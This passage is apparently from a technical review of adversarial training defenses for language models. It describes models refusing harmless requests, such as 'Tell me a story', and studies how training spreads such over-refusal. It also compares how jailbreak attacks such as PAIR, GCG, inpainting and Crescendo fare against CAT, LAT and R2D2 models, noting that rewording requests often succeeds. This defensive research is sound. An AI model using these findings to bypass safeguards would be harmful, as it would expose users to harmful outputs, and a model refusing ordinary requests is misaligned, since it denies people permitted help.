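Varying $\beta$ gives no clearer support for the theory. As $\beta$ rose from 0.2 to 1.0, GCG's success rate on Vicuna went from 13.8% to 16.2%, with a low of 12.0% and a high of 30.0% in between. On Qwen2.5 it stayed between 14.2% and 18.8%, also with no trend. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimizer's normalization of gradients hides the effect of $\beta$. But normalization cancels a rescaling of the whole loss, and $\beta$ rescales only the penalty term. Normalization could therefore hide the effect only if the penalty already dominated the gradient. ER-CAT may be a useful variant of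 CAT, but its results are weak evidence for the theory behind it.

### A correlation from four points

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether models that resist continuous attacks also tend to resist text attacks. In Gemma models trained with CAPO, they found a correlation of 0.99 ($p=0.0075$) between the loss of the continuous attack and the loss of GCG, a text attack. They concluded that continuous training can be a reliable substitute for discrete training.

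The reported correlation ($r=0.99$, $p=0.0075$) must be based on four data points, all from versions of one 2-billion-parameter model trained with one method. With four points, the standard two-sided test gives $p=1-|r|$ exactly, so $p=0.0075$ corresponds to $r=0.9925$, which rounds to 0.99. Three points would give a $p$-value above 0.06, and five would give about 0.002 or less.

A correlation across four points can be real, but a general tendency to refuse could easily explain this one. Xhonneux and colleagues varied CAPO's settings in their Gemma experiments and got models ranging from barely robust to robust but useless. A model that training has pushed further toward refusing everything will resist both attacks better, even if learning to resist one gives no specific protection against the other. The correlation is also between losses, and a higher GCG loss doesn't always mean that fewer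 attacks succeed.

Continuous attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation still broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones. Xhonneux and colleagues ran this test to rule out gradient obfuscation, in which a model seems robust only because its gradients have become useless to the attacker. The result shows that the attacker's search still worked. It also shows that some embeddings still produce harmful answers after training, so the model's safety depends on whether any text can have the same effect.

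### Cheap attacks as predictors

A much larger comparison comes from Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They attacked 33 open models with six text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on 300 harmful requests. The six attacks together supplied 727 prompts per request, and one harmful answer was enough to count as a success. Beyer and colleagues then checked how well three cheaper tests predicted the combined success rate:

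- an embedding attack
- prefilling the start of the model's answer
- the plain harmful request, with no attack at all

The full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100, while the embedding attack took about five. Across model families, the plain request ranked the models best, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. The embedding attack estimated the actual success rate better, because most models refuse nearly all plain requests and so get almost the same score. It also ranked the models better when Beyer and colleagues used fewer than 50 requests.

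These results support screening candidate models with tests that take little compute before running GCG, but they do little to explain why continuous training works. If a model's response to plain requests predicts its robustness to text attacks at least as well as its response to embedding attacks does, both tests may mostly measure how strongly the model tends to refuse. A sharper test would compare models that refuse plain requests equally often and check whether those that better resist embedding attacks also better resist GCG. Beyer and colleagues didn't make that comparison. For continuous adversarial training, they looked at only four checkpoints of Llama 3 8B, and the results of all three tests closely tracked robustness to the text attacks.

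Better evidence of a shared mechanism comes from a different task, removing knowledge from models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much hazardous biology knowledge each of eleven attacks could recover from 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget it. Attacks on embeddings and hidden activations tended to succeed on the same models as the best text attack. Three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in the eleven attacks' success, which Che and colleagues take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. If so, training against one kind of attack could plausibly protect against another.

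However, 64 of the 65 models are checkpoints from runs of just eight methods, so they are far from independent. For jailbreaks, Che and colleagues tested only nine models and found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the standard text attacks. Tampering attacks did correlate well with Cascade, a private attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation.

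## Measured robustness against discrete attacks

Models trained only on continuous attacks resist optimized suffixes almost as well as R2D2 does, although their training never includes a suffix. They are much weaker against reworded requests. When an attacker can try several methods, CAT and R2D2 models usually give harmful answers to more than half of the test requests.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies. In each, the researchers were also presenting their own training method, so none is a neutral test.

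### Suffix attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models on the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set and compared them with the original models and the released R2D2 model. One attack, in-context learning (ICL), puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. The researchers graded the ICL answers by hand because some were too garbled for HarmBench's grader, which scored all the other attacks. The table gives success rates in percent.

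| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
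| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the list of training settings identify it as CAT.

GCG's success rate fell on every model, by 20 to 70 percentage points. Phi-3-mini with CAPO gave no harmful answers to GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR. This is the basis for the paper's claim of up to 100% robustness, although ICL still succeeded on 7 of the 40 requests.

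Sheshadri and colleagues compared R2D2 with the continuous methods, starting each from Llama 2 7B Chat. They ran six attacks and scored the answers with two graders, StrongREJECT (which uses GPT-4o) and HarmBench's. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent under StrongREJECT, then under HarmBench's grader.

| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | Embedding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 1.0 |
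| PAIR | 17.7 / 39.0 | 6.5 / 18.0 | 3.0 / 17.7 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 / 59.4 | 7.3 / 21.5 | 4.3 / 14.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 / 22.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 2.1 |
| GCG | 16.8 / 41.7 | 0.7 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 8.0 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 / 94.9 | 2.6 / 11.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Models trained with R2D2 resisted GCG and AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided search over tokens, better than models trained on embedding attacks. They did worse against prefilling and against many-shot prompts, which contain many examples of compliance. LAT did worse than R2D2 only on GCG under the StrongREJECT grader. R2D2's advantage on GCG is small because both kinds of training removed most of the original vulnerability.

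Some of that protection may come from refusal training rather than from the attacks used in training. On Llama 3 8B, refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding LAT cut it to 0.9%. The attacks used in training mattered more against PAIR, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone and fell to 3.3% with LAT added.

Dékány and colleagues, who developed none of these three methods, tested the released Zephyr models and found the same GCG success rates as Xhonneux and colleagues, 0% for R2D2 and 5% for CAT. BEAST, another suffix search, succeeded on 87.5% of requests against the original Zephyr and on none against a CAT model they had retrained. But GCG still succeeded on 37.5% of requests against Mistral 7B after they trained it with CAT.

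### Reworded requests

The same audit covers seven ways of making a request. Dékány and colleagues used the first 40 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyrighted text, and ran the models with 4-bit weights. In the table, "human" means jailbreak prompts written by people, and "retrained" means models that Dékány and colleagues trained themselves with the public code.

| Model | Training | Plain | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human | Any attack |
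|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | none | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| | R2D2, released | 7.5 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 45 | 77.5 |
| | CAT, released | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| | CAT, retrained | 0 | 25 | 27.5 | 55 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 25 | 45 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90 |
| | CAT, retrained | 0 | 30 | 47.5 | 70 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 82.5 |
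| | LAT, released | 2.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| | LAT, retrained | 2.5 | 30 | 20 | 37.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | none | 15 | 57.5 | 75 | 82.5 | 37.5 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| | CAT, retrained | 2.5 | 30 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| | LAT, retrained | 2.5 | 30 | 30 | 42.5 | 0 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | none | 10 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
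| | CAT, retrained | 0 | 27.5 | 40 | 65 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 82.5 |

CAT did not protect Llama 3 against TAP or PAIR. PAIR succeeded on 27 of the 40 requests before training and 28 after. Larger models did no better, and PAIR still succeeded on 65% of requests to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The attacks that CAT stops (GCG, BEAST, AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks and in-context examples) all leave the original request somewhere in the prompt, while PAP, TAP and PAIR reword it. A plausible explanation is that CAT teaches a model to recognize HarmBench-style requests very reliably, whatever surrounds them, but not the same intent in other words. LAT fits this pattern less well, since human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 25% of requests against the released Llama 3 model, slightly more than PAIR did.

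PAP succeeded on 65% of requests against R2D2 and 40% against the released CAT model, while human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 45% and 5%, respectively. Training on real suffixes therefore didn't give better protection against real text in general.

### How much 40 requests can show

GCG succeeded on 5 of 40 requests (12.5%) against the retrained Zephyr CAT model and 2 of 40 (5%) against the released one. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 4% to 27% and 1% to 17%, and Fisher's exact test gives $p=0.43$, so the difference could easily be chance. Detecting a true difference between 5% and 12.5% with 80% power would take about 220 requests per model, assuming independent samples. Even a score of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

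These intervals cover only the choice of requests. Attacks such as PAIR and TAP also involve randomness of their own, and Dékány and colleagues measured it by attacking the released Zephyr CAT model three times on the same requests:

| Run | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 70 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 40 |
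| 3 | 32.5 | 47.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 55 |

The paper's main comparison uses the first run, which has the highest any-attack success rate. R2D2 has only one full run, so comparing its 77.5% with CAT's 70% doesn't establish which model is more robust.

PAIR's success rate varied far more between runs than chance on individual requests would explain. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points, but it would have been about 6.5 if each request's probability of success had been the same in every run. Something must have changed the strength of the whole attack from run to run.

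A larger test, which gives a steadier estimate, used all 240 HarmBench test requests without copyrighted text. PAIR succeeded against CAT on 20.8% of them, and at least one attack succeeded on 56.2%. The test did not include GCG, which would have taken six days on an A100 for each model.

Numerical precision also affects the results. Dékány and colleagues trained another CAT version of Zephyr without 4-bit weights and tested it at full precision. The any-attack success rate was 90%, compared with 67.5% when they used 4-bit weights for both training and testing.

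### The conflict over PAIR

In the two studies of Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues found R2D2 much more vulnerable than CAT to PAIR, while Dékány and colleagues found the opposite. Xhonneux and colleagues also give two different figures for R2D2. The table below lists the PAIR results, including those for Llama 2 from Sheshadri and colleagues.

| Test | R2D2 | CAT or embedding attacks |
|---|---|---|
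| Xhonneux and colleagues, results table | 60% | 10% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, text | 40% | 10% |
| Dékány and colleagues, 40 HarmBench requests | 7.5% | 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% (three runs) |
| Dékány and colleagues, 240 HarmBench requests | not tested | 20.8% |
| Dékány and colleagues, 40 harmful XSTest requests | 87.5% | 0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, StrongREJECT | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, HarmBench grader | 18.0% | 17.7% |

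The CAT figures hardly conflict, because 10% is well within the range of the three runs. The R2D2 figures are harder to reconcile, because PAIR succeeded on 3 requests in one study and on 24 (or 16) in the other, and that gap is too large to attribute to the choice of requests.

The attack is a more likely cause than the final grader, since both studies used HarmBench's grader. Differences in training can't be the cause, because both used the released R2D2 model. Dékány and colleagues ran 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, with Mixtral 8x7B writing the prompts and GPT-4o judging progress. Xhonneux and colleagues list no settings for PAIR, so the two attacks can't be compared directly.

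Two results suggest that the PAIR attack on R2D2 in the MixAT tests was unusually weak. When Dékány and colleagues tested R2D2 with PAIR prompts optimized against a CAT model, 20% succeeded, compared with 7.5% of the prompts optimized against R2D2 itself. At least eight of the 40 requests therefore had a PAIR-style rewording that worked, but the direct attack succeeded on only three. On the harmful half of XSTest, PAIR succeeded on 87.5% of requests against R2D2 and on none against the released CAT model.

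The prompt format may also matter. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2's robustness depends heavily on using its chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. They also found that R2D2 tends to refuse commands such as "Tell me" but accept the same request after "Could you please". A small difference in the template or the attacker model's style could therefore change the PAIR rate. Politeness alone seems to have a modest effect, though. When they rephrased the HarmBench requests politely, R2D2 answered 12.5%, the CAT version of Zephyr answered none, and the original Zephyr answered 52.5%.

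The results suggest that R2D2 is no better than continuous training against PAIR, and that 7.5% is probably too low. The size of any difference is uncertain. PAIR results for CAT also vary widely on other models. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests in Dékány and colleagues' tests but only 5% in Fu and Wang's.

### A LAT model that others could not reproduce

The released Llama 3 LAT model has an any-attack success rate of 40%, the lowest in the MixAT audit among models adversarially trained only on continuous attacks. Dékány and colleagues trained the same base model with the official LAT code and measured a rate of 67.5%.

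The two models probably differ. Randomness in the attacks could explain a gap of that size, since the any-attack rate for a single CAT model varied by 30 points, but the retrained model was also weaker against attacks with less randomness. GCG succeeded on seven requests instead of none ($p\approx0.01$), and human-written jailbreaks, which come from a fixed collection, succeeded on 21 instead of 10.

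The retrained model was also less prone to refuse harmless requests, so the published code may have produced a different balance between robustness and helpfulness, and more tuning might bring the retrained model closer to the released one. No LAT model was available for Zephyr, so Dékány and colleagues trained two versions. At least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests against the first version and 52.5% against the second, but the second did worse than guessing on MMLU. LAT's best results therefore come from one released model and its developers' experiments, and other researchers can't yet count on reproducing them.

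### A broader set of attacks

Hu and colleagues retested continuous training in February 2026 on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They used the released Llama 3 LAT model and trained CAT models with their own modified version of the method. An attack counted as successful if any of its prompts drew an answer that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5.

The evaluation also included an attack called inpainting, in which a diffusion language model starts from a harmful answer and fills in prompts likely to lead to it. The attack uses 1,024 of these prompts. For comparison, each plain request was sent 1,000 times with random sampling.

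| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain, 1,000 times | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| | LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |

Inpainting accounts for nearly all of the any-attack rate. Without it, the rate on Llama 3 would be between 13% and 17% for CAT and between 15% and 25% for LAT. The any-attack rate therefore depends strongly on which attacks the researchers include, and a low rate shows only that those attacks failed. The released LAT model had an any-attack rate of 40% in the MixAT audit and 94% here.

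Best-of-N also had 1,000 attempts per request, but its success rate fell from 99% on the original Llama 3 to 0% on both trained models, so the number of attempts doesn't explain inpainting's success. Best-of-N scrambles and misspells the request, whereas inpainting supplies fluent prompts with different wording. This fits the earlier pattern in which CAT fails mainly when the wording changes.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues modified CAT and CAPO to give more weight to the attacked prompts with the highest loss, which lowered attack success in most of their tests on four models. The change helped most where the original method had left the model quite vulnerable. On Zephyr, their best CAT variant had an average attack success rate of 3.88% over four attacks, compared with 85.63% for the original model.

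Comparisons between papers also need care because the same name can refer to different procedures. The R2D2 baseline in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) follows a later adaptation rather than Mazeika and colleagues' original schedule. It trains in four to seven rounds, depending on the model and the available compute.

### Errors in grading

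Grader mistakes can inflate the measured success rate of attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, an attack with 1,000 tries would appear to succeed on 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The zero success rates for Best-of-N suggest that StrongREJECT rarely makes this mistake on plain refusals. It could make the mistake more often on inpainting prompts, which may draw harmless answers instead of refusals.

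The graders' known errors include both false positives and false negatives. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated by hand that in some cases most of the attacks StrongREJECT counted as successful had failed, and HarmBench's grader counted even more successes. Xhonneux and colleagues found several harmful answers that HarmBench's grader had missed.

In a human audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders based on language models did no better on average than a coin flip on the unusual outputs that attacks produce. The audit didn't include adversarially trained models, so we can't infer from it how wrong the rates above are. A flawed grader can also create a difference between models where none exists. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) measured attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B with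 a grader that looked for set refusal phrases but missed refusals with curly apostrophes. With a language model as the grader, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), who include several of CAT's developers, argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable graders can make it impossible to compare defenses fairly. This objection applies to differences of a few points between R2D2, CAT and LAT, but not to the large drops in GCG's success rate, because those appear in several studies with different graders.

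### Adaptive and multi-turn attacks

An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the model or its defense. Xhonneux and colleagues ran an existing adaptive attack with its published commands. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini but on none against the versions trained with CAT or CAPO. It also failed on all 39 requests against Zephyr trained with CAT.

LAT did much worse in a later test. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded on 75% of JailbreakBench requests against a model trained with untargeted LAT and on 30% against one trained with targeted LAT. PAIR succeeded on 30% and 13%, respectively. GCG succeeded on 1% against either model, so a low GCG rate is weak evidence of robustness to more flexible attacks.

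Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break their Llama 3 LAT model by hand. This was relatively difficult, but they found conversational prompts that worked.

None of the four main studies tests CAT or LAT against multi-turn attacks. The nearest evidence concerns circuit breakers, a related defense that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content. In Hu and colleagues' single-turn tests, GCG succeeded 3% of the time and PAIR 9% against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, about the same as against CAT. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested the same defense with Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. Across ten harmful goals with 20 attempts each, 54.2% of the attacks succeeded, whereas the defense's developers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks.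 CAT and LAT may have the same weakness, but they train the model differently, so they would need to be tested directly.

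## Over-refusal and lost capability

A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of 0%, and training can lower the rate simply by making a model refuse more prompts of every kind. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of harmful requests, and training then makes the model refuse a random half of everything it used to answer. The attack now succeeds on 20%, although the model is no better at recognizing harm. The robustness results for R2D2, CAT and LAT therefore mean little without the share of harmless requests that the same models still answer.

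### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Both kinds of training pair every harmful request with a refusal and lower the loss when that refusal becomes more probable. The loss doesn't require the refusal to depend on the user's intent, so the model can lower it by responding to any feature the harmful requests share, such as a violent word, a sensitive topic or the grammar of a command. The utility data should correct this, but only for requests similar to those it contains, and UltraChat probably includes few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

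The attacks used in training may add to over-refusal. The attacker alters each prompt to make a compliant answer more likely, and the model is trained to refuse anyway, which may teach it to refuse on weaker signs of harm. Continuous training protects against adversarial suffixes only because the model learns to refuse more than the perturbed prompts it was trained on, and this can extend to harmless requests.

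### Zephyr before and after training

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, and pairs them with unsafe prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives "kill a process" as an example of a safe phrase with an alarming keyword. Liu and colleagues note that XSTest may be getting easier for the newest models. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote a second test, Harmless, which has 40 plain requests in the style of HarmBench, including "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake".

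Dékány and colleagues ran both tests on Zephyr 7B. The XSTest and Harmless columns show the percentage of requests that each model answered, and the MT-Bench scores are out of 100.

| Training | XSTest | Harmless | MMLU | MT-Bench | Any-attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8 | 100 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 100 |
| R2D2, released | 33.6 | 30 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 77.5 |
| CAT, released | 50.8 | 97.5 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 70 |
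| CAT, retrained | 50.0 | 95 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 67.5 |

R2D2 refused 28 of the 40 plain requests and about two-thirds of the XSTest prompts. The released CAT model refused only one plain request but still refused about half of XSTest. CAT therefore seems to have made Zephyr refuse requests that sound dangerous, while R2D2 made it refuse many ordinary commands as well. CAT was less selective on Llama 3 8B, where the trained model answered only 26 of the 40 plain requests.

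These models' refusals on XSTest correspond poorly to whether a prompt is harmful. Without any attack, the original Zephyr gave harmful answers to 25% of a sample of 40 unsafe prompts, and the R2D2 and CAT models gave none. But CAT also refused about half of the safe prompts, and R2D2 refused about two-thirds. Despite R2D2's extra refusals, the PAIR attack still succeeded on most of the same unsafe prompts.

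R2D2's losses may be partly due to its different starting point, a base model. XSTest scores can also vary a lot between training runs. When Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with their method, MixAT, using three random seeds, compliance ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%. A 17-point gap between single R2D2 and CAT models could therefore arise by chance, though the two CAT models scored almost the same. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap on plain requests, 12 answers against 39.

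Larger models fared no better. CAT lowered XSTest compliance from 99.2% to 52.4% on Qwen2.5 14B and from 98.8% to 42.0% on Qwen2.5 32B.

### Commands and chat templates

The R2D2 model is sensitive to polite wording even in harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Datasets of harmful requests consist mostly of commands such as "Tell me" and "Give instructions", so a model can lower its training loss by refusing commands.

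This helps explain how the R2D2 model could score reasonably well on MT-Bench while refusing most of the Harmless requests. A general conversation test reveals over-refusal only if its questions are phrased like the harmful training data.

Inconsistent use of the chat template also distorts the results. Researchers normally use the template when they attack a chat model but omit it when they run MMLU, so the robustness score measures the model in chat mode, where it may refuse almost everything, while the capability score measures it outside that mode. People who use the model through a chat interface always get the template, whatever they ask.

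Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to the models with the template switched on and counted refusals:

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 | |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 20 | 2 | |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 20 | | |
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | 217 | | 308 |

The original models refused none of the exam questions. R2D2 refused 5.4% of them and CAT's version of Zephyr refused 3.8%, so CAT's advantage was much smaller here than on Harmless.

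Dékány and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy with and without the template. Without it, R2D2 scored 56.1%, almost the same as the original Zephyr's 56.2%. With it, R2D2 scored 47.8% and the original 55.6%. The usual test, which omits the template, had therefore hidden a loss of nearly eight points. CAT's score hardly depended on the template (54.8% without it and 55.2% with it).

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

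Even with the template, multiple-choice scoring can miss refusals. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual procedure compares the probabilities of the possible answers without generating a response. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the correct option 0.06 and the other three options 0.04 between them. A user would usually get a refusal, but the model would still get full marks for the question.

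Tests of written answers show larger losses than multiple-choice tests. Dékány and colleagues found that after CAT, Qwen2.5 14B lost 1.2 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge (from 77.7% to 76.5%), but 13.5 points on MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation (from 85.3 to 71.8). The 32B model lost 1.4 and 13.0 points.

Fu and Wang found even greater damage with AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions with open-ended answers. Llama 3 70B graded each answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the scoring corrected for answer length. A win rate of 50% means the two models' answers are equally good. The table gives win rates in percent, including those for two sets of loss cut-offs and for ER-CAT.

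| Model | Original | CAT, original cut-offs | CAT, relaxed cut-offs | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 23.6 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 52.5 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 71.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 38.9 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

In the main CAT runs, which used the relaxed cut-offs, Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, while Qwen2.5's fell only from 91% to 77%. The two models started with the same win rate and went through the same training, so a developer can't assume that settings that work on one model won't damage another.

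A low win rate could come from refusals or from worse answers, and Fu and Wang don't separate the two. If every refusal counted as a loss and Mistral's other answers were as good as before, the model would have to refuse about 83% of ordinary instructions for its win rate to fall to 16%. Dékány and colleagues' CAT version of Mistral answered 90% of the Harmless requests, so refusals on that scale seem unlikely. However, the two groups used different versions of Mistral and trained different parts of the network.

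### LAT's losses, as first reported and after retraining

Sheshadri and colleagues reported much smaller side effects. On Llama 3 8B, LAT lowered MMLU from 63.8% to 61.3% and MT-Bench from 83.9 to 82.9, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. They compared LAT with other methods on Llama 2 7B. R2D2 lowered MMLU from 46.4% to 44.1% and MT-Bench from 63.3 to 56.9, while training on embedding attacks alone lowered them to 44.8% and 62.2. LAT did better than both on two of the three measures of general performance (MMLU, MT-Bench and compliance with harmless requests).

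The compliance rates suggest that the attacks aren't the main cause of over-refusal in Llama 2. The original model complied with 97.6% of harmless requests, and refusal training without any attack lowered this to 93.6%. The rate was 93.8% after R2D2, 94.4% after embedding attacks and 96.2% after LAT. With standard errors of 1.6 to 3.5 points, none of the trained models clearly differs from the others. The released R2D2 model refuses most commands, but the R2D2 result here shows that training on suffixes doesn't always have that effect.

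However, this was an easier test than XSTest. GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests to match the style of the harmful ones, and nothing in that procedure ensures that they sound dangerous. When Dékány and colleagues tested the released Llama 3 LAT model, it answered all 40 Harmless requests but only 63.6% of XSTest. They also trained LAT models themselves with the official code:

| Model | Training | ARC-Easy | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest | Any-attack success rate |
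|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 79.1 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 98.0 | 90 |
| | LAT, released | 73.1 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 40 |
| | LAT, retrained | 57.9 | 55.9 | 72.2 | 84.4 | 67.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 81.0 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 100 |
| | LAT with KL penalty | 50.3 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| | LAT with fine-tuning | 31.7 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 38.4 | 52.5 |

The retrained Llama 3 model lost 21 points on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, but only one point on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. Qwen trained with CAT had shown the reverse pattern, scoring well on multiple-choice tests but less well in conversation. Either kind of test alone can therefore miss a loss of capability.

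Dékány and colleagues found LAT difficult to tune on Zephyr because gains in robustness consistently came with noticeable drops in compliance and ARC scores. The small losses that Sheshadri and colleagues measured may therefore be hard to match on a new model.

### XSTest scores from different papers

XSTest scores from different papers aren't comparable, even for models without adversarial training. Hu and colleagues measured compliance of 66.0% for the original Llama 3 8B, while Dékány and colleagues measured 98.0%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 74.8% and 99.2%. The released Llama 3 LAT model scored 44.4% in one paper and 63.6% in the other.

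These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 250, so both groups probably used the same safe prompts. Their results more likely differ because of the rule for counting an answer as compliant. Dékány and colleagues checked only for refusals, while a stricter rule might also count partial or evasive answers as non-compliant. Differences in prompt format could contribute too.

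The size of a loss is therefore meaningful only within one paper. In Hu and colleagues' tests, CAT lowered Llama 3's compliance from 66.0% to 46.4%, a loss of about 20 points. Comparing that 46.4% with the 98.0% that Dékány and colleagues reported for the original model would wrongly suggest a loss of more than 50 points.

Hu and colleagues also point out that circuit-breaker training included XSTest prompts. The resulting Llama 3 model scored 67.2% on XSTest, slightly above the original model, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat other harmless requests.

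### Reducing the damage

One remedy is to replace ordinary fine-tuning on utility data with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which Sheshadri and colleagues generally found to work better for LAT. The penalty compares the trained model's predictions $p_\theta$ with the original model's $p_{\theta_0}$ on the same ordinary prompts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)=\sum_y p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

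The penalty is zero at the start of training and grows as the model drifts from the original. Suppose the original model answers the chocolate-cake request with probability 0.98 and refuses with probability 0.02. If these are the only two outcomes, the penalty is about 0.05 when training raises the probability of refusal to 0.1, and about 0.60 when that probability reaches 0.5.

Dékány and colleagues' two LAT models on Zephyr had less favorable results. The fine-tuned version's XSTest compliance fell to 38.4%. The KL version's compliance stayed at 93.2%, but largely because the model remained vulnerable, with at least one attack succeeding on 97.5% of requests.

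The penalty also protects only the kind of prompt it is computed on. When Hu and colleagues used UltraChat for the penalty in their version of CAT, Llama 3's MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 63.7%, but its compliance on XSTest dropped by 20 points. Including harmless requests that sound dangerous in the penalty's data might help, but the test would then need different prompts to avoid the problem with circuit breakers.

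Fu and Wang found that Xhonneux and colleagues' loss cut-offs still allowed too much damage, so they made them take effect earlier, at 1.0 instead of 0.5 for the toward loss and at −3 instead of −5 for the away loss. The change raised the win rate on four of six models, most of all on Vicuna (from 23.6% to 36.7%). It made almost no difference on Llama 2 and lowered the win rate by nearly seven points on Llama 3.1. Averaged over the six models, it recovered about 3 of the 38 points lost under CAT. Fu and Wang list no attack success rates for the original cut-offs, so the change's effect on robustness is unknown.

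ER-CAT recovered more on Vicuna and Mistral, perhaps partly because it puts less weight on the adversarial loss, but its win rate was lower than CAT's on the other four models.

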